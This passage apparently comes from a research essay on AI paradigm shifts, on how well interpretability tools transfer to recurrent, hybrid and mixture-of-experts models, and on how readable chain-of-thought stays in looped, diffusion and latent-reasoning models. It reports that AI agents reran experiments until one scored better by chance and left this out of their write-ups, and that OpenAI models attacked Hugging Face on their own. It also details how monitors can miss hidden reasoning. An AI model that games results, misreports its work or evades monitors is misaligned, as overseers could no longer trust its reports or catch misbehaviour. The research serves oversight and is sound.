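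Both men cite Go as evidence. According to Greenblatt, between hours 15 and 40 of its training, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the strength of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat better than the best. It improved by about 1.9 standard deviations among human players with less than three times as much computing power, which corresponds to about four standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

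Greenblatt thinks this overstates the speed, because comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look faster than it would be if developers used the best model size for each budget. He estimates a gain of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power. A system would then need roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times as much computing power.

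If training runs grow fivefold a year, a 30-fold increase takes about two years, a 300-fold increase 3.5 years and a 38,000-fold increase 6.6 years. An overhang could remove much of this wait. A method that first worked with a 625th of the largest available budget could make a 300-fold jump at once, but one that first worked only on the largest cluster would have no overhang. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much hardware the first useful version needs, and there is no direct evidence on that.

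The other main disagreement is about imitation. Greenblatt argues that nearly any approach can mix learning from human data with trial and error, which would produce useful systems earlier and make capabilities rise more gradually. Byrnes doubts this, arguing that a person who automatically repeated whatever others said in the same situation, instead of asking what they meant, would learn less. He expects a system that relied on imitation to be no better than a language model. Greenblatt replies that people can learn from human data without copying it so crudely, and that language models are evidence of how useful such data is.

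Byrnes compared today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were fairly strong but weaker than the best human players. Greenblatt thinks this comparison supports a slower change, because it implies that language models would first automate a good deal of human work, and that their successor would then need a year or two and vast amounts of hardware to beat the best humans.

Another of Byrnes's critics argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, each part of the brain's algorithm probably gave some benefit before the others existed. If there were 20 such parts, AI researchers could find a few, build something useful and still have years of work ahead. A reader objected that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might see no movement until they added the last piece. Researchers copying the brain's algorithm, unlike evolution,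 don't need every intermediate version to work.

Byrnes's scenario is possible, but his figure of 0 to 30 person-years is an intuition about an algorithm that nobody has seen. AI's development so far gives more support to Greenblatt's replies, although all of that evidence comes from other kinds of system. Byrnes's forecast that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming tools already looks doubtful. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved even if billions of dollars were spent on it, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved it.

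### Whether today's models could find their successor

If language models could invent a better approach themselves, the number of people working on alternatives would matter much less. Their ability to prove theorems is only partial evidence that they can, because a proof is comparatively easy to check, while a new training method needs experiments and judgement about which results to trust.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI, in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and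 decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the team compared results after similar amounts of time. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, although they noted in their transcripts that this would be misleading. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

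GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the models also had trouble implementing a known idea. The task was far easier than finding a successor to language models, because it required one improvement to their training.

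Most other tests favour AI agents by giving them a clear score to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives this as its main objection to using benchmarks to judge how close AI is to automating its own development. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test using two unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

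Agents do better at tuning. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents improve a training program. They found real gains by adjusting the optimizer's settings and adding a scaling factor inside attention, though some of the changes were as trivial as a new random seed. Karpathy did not yet consider this novel research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly writes in the newsletter Import AI that he is very confident AI will keep improving at engineering, but he sees little evidence so far of "paradigm-shifting insights".

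For now, language models are better at speeding up a search that people direct than at choosing where to search. They might increase concentration on transformers, because an agent that tunes an existing transformer quickly gets a clear score. But they could also make alternatives easier to test, as they did for Llion Jones's machine-learning framework.

Google DeepMind's own accounts of how much AI speeds up its work are hard to reconcile. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in late November. Both statements could be true if AI's help offset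 research getting harder, or if its contribution grew quickly during the autumn.

Forecasts of what comes next are uncertain for the same reason. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate over how much AI could accelerate AI research relies on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. The limits found in Epoch's test may also be temporary. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are improving quickly on METR's evaluations and that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

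### Warning time

When a new method needs more hardware than exists, outsiders get some warning because new data centres have to be built. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and such projects are hard to hide. When there is an overhang, meaning that enough hardware already exists, outsiders lose that warning because a company can switch its chips to a new training run without anyone outside noticing.

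Alexander thinks a stall in language models would be a poor reason to relax. It might last only a few months, and the next advance could start from the level of capability already reached. Governments that postponed their preparations when progress slowed would gain almost no time.

Byrnes expects even less warning, because a small group could do the important work while most people still considered it a minor research topic. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough hardware to train a system with the new method once it was known, so monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. He also expects these systems to be much harder to align than language models, and concludes that safety researchers have to prepare before the approach looks relevant.

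Greenblatt expects the rise of a new approach to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Much of that period would involve useful systems on large clusters, which evaluators could test and governments could track. If AI agents find the new approach, the earliest sign would probably be a jump in their research ability inside one company. Outsiders would learn of it in time only if the company published its results or gave independent evaluators access to its unreleased models.

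## Whether tools for reading a model's internals carry over

If a new approach could take over with little warning, safety researchers would need techniques that work on it almost immediately. One candidate is interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes along the way. It could show, for example, that a model has the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers developed most current methods on transformers that write one token at a time, and lists transfer to other architectures as an open problem.

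An interpretability method may run on a new architecture but be less accurate there, and even an accurate method may show that earlier findings no longer hold. A thermometer made for water may be just as accurate in cooking oil, but oil does not boil at 100 °C. Interpretability studies often test only whether the method runs, only whether it is accurate, or only whether the earlier findings hold.

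### What each tool needs from a model

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of these numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to the numbers in it. Mamba and other modern recurrent models also have a residual stream.

Three tools need only a list of activations, and it matters little which architecture produced it. One is the probe, a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train on labelled examples to detect something in the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

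A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers record the activations h on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, then subtract one average from the other:

v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

While the model runs, they replace h with h + α · v. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

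A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by learning a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders from the Qwen Team, uses about 65,000 features for a model with 4,096 numbers per token and allows only 50 or 100 to be active at once. Researchers can read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Chinese text".

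The tuned lens needs more from the model. It relies on every layer adding to the same running list:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model converts the list into next-token probabilities. The tuned lens applies a small learned correction to the list at an earlier layer, then converts the result the same way, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. An older version, the logit lens, leaves out the correction.

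Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. In transformers they have concentrated on attention heads, because the attention table shows which earlier tokens each head draws on. A purely recurrent model has no such table, but activation patching, a common way to test a proposed circuit, does not require attention. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes.

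### The first direct test

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether three findings about transformers also hold in recurrent models. They compared two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, with the transformers BTLM and Llama 2, using models of at most about 7 billion parameters. The comparison between Mamba and BTLM is the cleanest, because the two were similar in size and were trained on the same text.

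The team tested steering with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours relevant to safety. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The largest change in a behaviour's probability was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on flattery or refusal in either model. It also affected some behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV were more consistent from layer to layer.

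The team then steered the recurrent memory itself, which is not possible in transformers. They calculated a vector from the memory in the same way and added it just before the model began to answer. With a vector for French rather than English, RWKV told a story in French about a dog. Steering the memory and the activations together worked slightly better than either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, possibly because changing the activations already changes the memory.

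The tuned lens also worked. Its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as in transformers, and were better than the logit lens's. Mamba's early layers returned the input token instead of predicting the next one, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read and write tokens.

The third experiment is the closest to a safety application. The team trained models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested whether the probes could find the correct answer on hard questions that mentioned Bob. They also tried to use the probes' outputs to detect when a model was in its "Bob" mode. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

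| Probing method | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Detecting "Bob", Mamba | Detecting "Bob", BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on paired statements | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM with paired statements, but its results for the eleven tasks average 0.71, so Mamba's advantage is smaller than the summary suggests. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes were about as accurate as chance in both models.

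These tools ran and were about as accurate as on transformers. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit analysis, where the architecture should matter most.

### Whether different architectures learn the same features

A labelled dictionary of features would be more useful if other architectures learned similar features. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on two small models, Pythia, a transformer, and a Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74.

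For comparison, two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point averaged 0.76, and two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model averaged 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore made hardly more difference than retraining the same one. When the team compared individual neurons instead of features, it found almost no match.

Simple features, such as punctuation marks and parts of words, matched best. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for deception would presumably be complex, so the high average is less informative about the features that matter most for safety.

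In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a much more striking result: 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. They counted any score above 0.35 as strong alignment, and the highest was only 0.41. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens would pass if they shared only 52. The team chose the threshold after seeing the scores and did not compare the scores with those of random pairs, so this study adds little to the evidence from Wang and colleagues.

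### Induction without attention heads

The best-studied circuit in transformers performs induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story begins "Captain Flint sailed" and later mentions "Captain" again, a model should predict "Flint" next.

A transformer that has read "Captain Flint" typically uses two attention heads in different layers to predict "Flint" the next time "Captain" appears. At "Flint", the first head looks back one token and records that "Captain" came before. When "Captain" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, finds the token with that record, "Flint", and raises its probability.

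Mamba cannot directly access the earlier "Flint", so it has to store the pair "Captain Flint" in its memory. Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution, which blends a token with the three before it. Using activation patching, Wang and colleagues traced induction in their Mamba mainly to layer 17. The convolution there combines "Captain" and "Flint", and the layer writes the pair into memory one token late, at "sailed". The team does not know why the write is delayed. When "Captain" returns, the model uses it to retrieve "Flint".

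Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on a similar task, looking up one of 32 pairs. The best transformers gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 100%, and the best Mamba gave it about 90%. Mamba failed completely without its convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, but a convolution covering two tokens was enough. In a version of the task where the paired tokens did not have to be next to each other, Mamba could learn without convolutions, and it then developed a two-layer method like the transformer's.

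Wang and colleagues conclude that both architectures use the same algorithm, while Arora and colleagues stress that similar accuracy can hide different mechanisms. These conclusions are compatible, because both architectures store a pair and look it up later but use different components to do so. The description of the algorithm therefore carries over from transformers to Mamba, but anyone who monitored a transformer through the attention heads known as induction heads would have to find the equivalent parts of Mamba from scratch.

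### Hybrid models

Hybrids are a more pressing case because several of the strongest open models already mix recurrent and attention layers. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes experiments that disabled parts of two kinds of hybrid, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and concludes that only the attention layers retrieve information from earlier text. If so, researchers could study retrieval in a hybrid by looking only at its few attention layers.

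Two later studies show that examining only the attention layers would miss half the mechanism. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they removed the earliest recurrent layer, accuracy fell to 5% or less, although every attention layer was intact. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts that asked about different keys. At the last token, they copied the output of the recurrent layers just before the main retrieving layer from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases. So the recurrent layers determine which key to look up, and the attention layers retrieve its value.

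Removing those same recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-9B left its accuracy at 100% on the main version of the task, because later attention layers compensated. A researcher whose only test was removing parts of the model would have concluded that the recurrent layers did not matter. In a smaller Qwen model, where no later layers compensated, the same removal cut accuracy to 13%.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division of work on two-step questions. For example, to say where the ball is, a model has to work out that it belongs to Alice and then find Alice. In four hybrids, including the RecurrentGemma-9B used in the 2025 study, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward to an attention layer, which looked up the place. In four of seven hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also retrieve facts from their own memory. Writing a different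 fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

Evidence also suggests that findings carry over between recurrent designs. IBM's Granite uses Mamba-2, while Qwen3.5 uses a relative of DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers that determine what to look for in Granite with those from Qwen3.5. The combined model answered 92 to 94% of questions correctly, though neither model's weights had been retrained.

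### Reading the recurrent memory

Sparse autoencoders run on hybrid models without modification. The Qwen Team used one training procedure for every layer of seven models, some from the older all-attention Qwen3 series and some from the hybrid Qwen3.5 series. However, the steering examples in *Qwen-Scope* use Qwen3. In one, suppressing a feature for Chinese text stopped a model from slipping into Chinese in an English answer.

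These autoencoders read the running list, but a recurrent model also keeps information in its memory, which is a table of numbers in models such as Qwen3.5. Each token changes the whole table by adding the product of two short lists. With 128 numbers in each list, 256 numbers determine the change to all 16,384 entries. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built an autoencoder whose features are also products of two lists, so one feature can replace one update.

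In 92.4% of cases, replacing an update with a learned feature changed the smallest Qwen3.5 model's final output less than deleting the update did. The figure for a small Mamba-2 model was 88.1%. But beating deletion is a fairly weak test, and the method did no better than chance on a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. When Young repeated the training with different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the individual features matched. The method shows that researchers can build tools for recurrent memory, but it is not yet ready for monitoring large models.

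Familiar tools can also give misleading results on a new recurrent design, even when it is a new version of the same architecture. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied tokens, such as line breaks, that write unusually strongly to Mamba's memory. In the first version of Mamba, the units that a probe picked out affected how the model handled these tokens. In Mamba-2, a second set of units had at least as large an effect as the probe's set, although the two sets shared only 13 of 254 members. The probe had found an important part of the mechanism, but someone who monitored only that part could miss the rest.

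Steering may be easier to adapt. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied some of the activations in seven small state-space models, which raised the models' scores by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks. But in Mamba, their procedure amplified 668 of 768 candidate activations. Steering improved general performance here, whereas safety researchers usually want to change one specific behaviour.

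### Mixture-of-experts models

Some findings fail to carry over even when the model still uses attention. Barez and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of their feedforward modules for each token, complicate activation patching. Changing the activations in one layer can change which experts later layers select, so it is hard to tell whether the output changed because of the copied information or because different experts processed the token.

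Other tools may work better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models with probes that could use only a few neurons. A single neuron inside an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly, while in dense models the information was spread over more neurons. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts. The comparison somewhat favours mixture-of-experts models, because the team used the result from the best-performing expert and tested that expert only on tokens the model had sent to it. The team also labelled whole experts by task, such as closing brackets in mathematical text.

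Some earlier results about dense networks do not hold for mixture-of-experts networks. Networks can store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. In small dense networks, the amount of overlap changes abruptly as concepts become rarer or more important. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found only gradual changes in small mixture-of-experts networks.

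### After a change of paradigm

If a recurrent language model replaced the transformer, probes, steering vectors, ordinary sparse autoencoders and the tuned lens would probably work soon afterwards. Researchers would have to retrain them, as they already do for every new transformer. Activation patching would still work too, but the maps of attention heads it has produced would no longer apply. Looped models and most text diffusion models keep attention, so more of those maps would carry over to them, though the parts might not work together in the same way.

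The tools would keep their existing weaknesses on a new architecture. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without any sign of failure. Most direct comparisons between architectures used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the tools' accuracy at the larger scale is still largely untested.

Carrying these tools over to a system that had not learned from human text would be much harder. All the comparisons above involve language models, and Wang and colleagues' two models learned from the same collection of text. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that the structure of language determines which features a model learns more than the architecture does. If so, a system that learned mainly from its own experience, the kind Byrnes expects, might share few features with today's models.

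Such a system would still have activations, so researchers could train probes and autoencoders on it, but the results would be hard to interpret. People label a feature by recognising what its examples have in common, which may be impossible if the system has developed a concept that people lack. If the system produced movements instead of words, the tuned lens would have no vocabulary to translate into.

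The tools have also been used on networks that don't process text. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers found years ago that the early layers of image networks detect edges. Wang and colleagues cite work that applied sparse autoencoders to a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. But people already understood edges and Othello, so they knew what to look for.

Probes raise the same problem. Researchers could test whether a robot's network represents the position of a cup, because they can see the cup. To train a probe for deception, they would need examples where they already knew the system was deceiving them. Paulo and colleagues created such examples by training models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The same approach might work on an unfamiliar system, but only for tasks where people can tell which answers are wrong.

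## Whether a model's reasoning would stay readable

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought without training a detector, whereas a probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception. Developers therefore use a second model, the monitor, to read what an AI agent writes as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers.

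Chains of thought also help people investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn 2026, in *Fortune*).

This kind of oversight works only if the important reasoning passes through text and the words mean roughly what they mean to people. Either condition could fail under a new approach to AI.

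### Why long reasoning passes through text

Inside a transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and forward to later tokens. It can get from the top layer back to the bottom one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A model with 48 layers can do many computations in parallel, but it can do only 48 layers' worth of successive steps before it writes a token. If a task takes thousands of steps and each depends on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results.

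In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argue that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". This argument does not cover easy tasks, which a model can complete without writing anything down. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text can mislead a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

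A model's written reasoning is readable because the model learned to write by predicting human text. Reinforcement learning makes readability somewhat less assured, because it rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, whether or not a person could follow it.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind turned the argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations between one readable point and the next. To find it, they break a model's computation into simple operations and count the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the previous one. For example, adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds,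 so making a layer much wider adds little depth.

Longer texts also add little depth. The team's upper bound on depth for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises the bound by only 140.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for any standard transformer:

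depth ≈ L · (4 · log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values the model keeps for each token, and S the number of tokens. For a model with 48 layers, 2,048 values per token and a text of 16,384 tokens, the terms in the bracket add up to 44 + 14 + 17 = 75, so the depth is 48 × 75 = 3,600. If the model runs its 48 layers four times for each token, as ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B does, each token passes through 192 layers and the depth is 14,400.

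Latent reasoning increases depth much more. After each reasoning step in Meta's COCONUT, for instance, the model feeds its final list of numbers back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so the unreadable chain gets longer with every step. The table applies the formula to four versions of the same 48-layer model.

| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3,600 |
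| Four loops per token | 14,400 |
| Eight loops per token | 28,800 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 3,600,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues, who work mainly at Redwood Research, found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. A small model with four loops is therefore within the range of today's deepest ordinary models, but a model that reasons without text for 1,000 steps is far outside it.

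Recurrent models are another concern, because their memory carries unreadable information from token to token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth of a classic recurrent network, meaning the number of steps in its longest path of computation, grows with the length of the text. With 48 layers and 100,000 tokens, the depth is about 100,000 steps. The recurrent layers in today's hybrid models add much less depth, because they use simpler updates that a computer can partly combine in parallel. Still, Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, which has such layers, has considerably more depth per layer than standard transformers, which they find somewhat concerning.

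The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a model could do, not how much it does. Under the Redwood definition, ordinary reinforcement learning cannot change the depth, so a model's score stays the same even if such training turns its chain of thought into gibberish. The definition also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long chains of trivial operations, and Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in the definition. The advantage is that a developer can calculate the depth before training a model.

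### A diffusion model that revises its text

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines the text diffusion model that Google DeepMind adapted from its Gemma 4 26B model. On each pass over its draft, DiffusionGemma calculates the probability of every token in its vocabulary at every position, and these probabilities determine which tokens it keeps.

The draft is readable, but the model also passes on a list of numbers for each position:

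s = p₁ · e₁ + p₂ · e₂ + … + p_V · e_V

Each e is the list of numbers that represents one of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and each p is that token's current probability. If the model gives "river" a probability of 60% and "lake" 30%, the resulting list is mostly a mixture of the lists for those two words, but the draft shows at most one of the words. DiffusionGemma could therefore process several options without its text showing that it did.

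The depth of the model depends on whether one treats these intermediate states as readable:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These figures come from a different counting method, so they are not comparable with the Redwood ones. The last row also assumes 48 passes, the worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly eight to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

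To find out which row describes the model better, the team removed most of the information from the lists, keeping the probabilities of only a few likely tokens at each position and setting all the others to one constant value. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when the team kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, so it evidently did not depend on complicated messages hidden in the full lists for these tasks.

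The few remaining tokens could still have been a private code, so the team compared them with the finished text in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest passes, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold matched or resembled the final token at the same position or one within ten places, so they were mostly guesses about what to write. The comparison is lenient, since a common word will often appear within ten places by chance. When the team kept the top eight tokens, many from the late passes matched nothing nearby in the finished text, probably because the model had already given most of the probability to its first choice and the other seven were noise.

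The results support the 1.1 figure for the tasks tested. But the released model still passes on the full lists, so a developer who wanted more assurance would have to run the restricted version.

Engels and colleagues then tested monitorability, or how well an observer can detect what drove a model's behaviour. In some tests, they changed the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. In others, they used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to find evidence of the one the model used. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder.

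Part of the reason may be that the answers ran over many blocks. DiffusionGemma finishes each block before starting the next, so it still works through a long answer from left to right. The team could not compare the models on some of the tests, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one open test designed to tempt models into it.

It is harder to reconstruct how the model reached an answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before its reasoning. After four passes, its best guess was 9. Over the next three passes, it worked out the reasoning further down the page, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 is excluded. The finished text doesn't show that the reasoning came before the corrected answer.

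In another case, a necessary step disappeared from the final text. The model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and only then replaced it with "Gold", so a monitor would have to read the intermediate drafts to see that step. The drafts can also contain two versions of a sentence at once, such as one with a two-digit answer and one with a one-digit answer, and these are hard to separate. So far, the team has seen this only when the model was deciding how to space its text, not when it was weighing different ideas.

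Engels and colleagues warn against assuming that future models will be as transparent as DiffusionGemma, which builds its lists of numbers from those for real words and so keeps them close to language. A model with a different design, or one trained heavily with reinforcement learning for correct answers, might develop internal states that no longer correspond to words.

### Looped models

Looping is a smaller change, because the model still writes one token at a time. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether extra loops make reasoning less readable, using two small Ouro models with an adjustable number of loops. On five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess. On the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor then judged whether the chain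 of thought acknowledged and used the guess or condition.

A model sometimes gets the answer right without any cue, so the team adjusted for this:

score = share of correct answers the monitor flags / share of correct answers due to the cue

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. Half of its correct answers are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags a quarter of the correct answers, the score is 50%. The team capped scores at 100%.

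The clearest changes appeared when the team told the models not to reveal the cue. These are the scores for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters:

| Task | Four loops (the default) | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

Scores stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks, which covered health, safety, law, knowledge and preferences. Weaker performance and shorter reasoning did not seem to cause the drops in score, since neither was significantly correlated with the change. In one logic puzzle, the model referred to the user's guess throughout its reasoning with four loops, used it to check its own work with six, and did not mention it with eight.

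The logic task had only 50 questions, and the team used only those on which the cue helped at every number of loops, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Eight loops is also twice the default. Still, the study suggests that giving a model more computation for each token can make it harder to monitor, even when its weights stay the same.

Looping did not make models less monitorable in general. Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told not to reveal the cue, the looped model averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all six. The models differed in training data and ability, so small differences in score mean little, but a large penalty for looping would probably have shown up.

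### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning is tempting mainly because it is fast. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to reason in 64 lists of numbers that it refined together. It started its answer about 36 times sooner than a version that reasoned in text, and averaged 63.6% on four programming tests, compared with 63.2% for the text version. But a version trained to answer without any reasoning scored 62.7%, so these tests hardly required reasoning, and the results do not show that latent reasoning can replace a long chain of thought on a hard problem.

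Without a text to read, a monitor has to use the model's internal numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) tested how well this works on small models based on Llama-3.2-1B. Some reasoned in text, some in latent states and some not at all. The researchers trained the models to rely on a hint to varying degrees, then tested whether monitors could tell when the hint had changed an answer.

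Probes that read the model's activations while it wrote the answer worked best in most cases, whether or not the model had reasoned in text. In mathematics, readable reasoning was about as useful as the probes because it often contradicted the answer. When a model had relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. The logit lens recovered enough of the latent calculations as text to close most of the gap.

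In everyday question answering, the reasoning text was less useful because a model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. When the team replaced the reasoning behind hint-driven answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, the monitor's accuracy score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor had relied on visible contradictions, which were rare in the models' own reasoning.

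Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal numbers mattered more than whether the reasoning was latent. But on an unfamiliar set of social questions, the probe for one latent model scored 0.53, barely better than chance, while the probe for the model that reasoned in text scored 0.76.

The probes also had an advantage they would lack in practice, because the team trained them on thousands of cases in which it knew whether the hint had mattered. A person who reads a chain of thought may notice misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, but a probe for reliance on hints detects only reliance on hints. Latent reasoning would therefore make misbehaviour harder to detect than these scores suggest, even if probes worked well.

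### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

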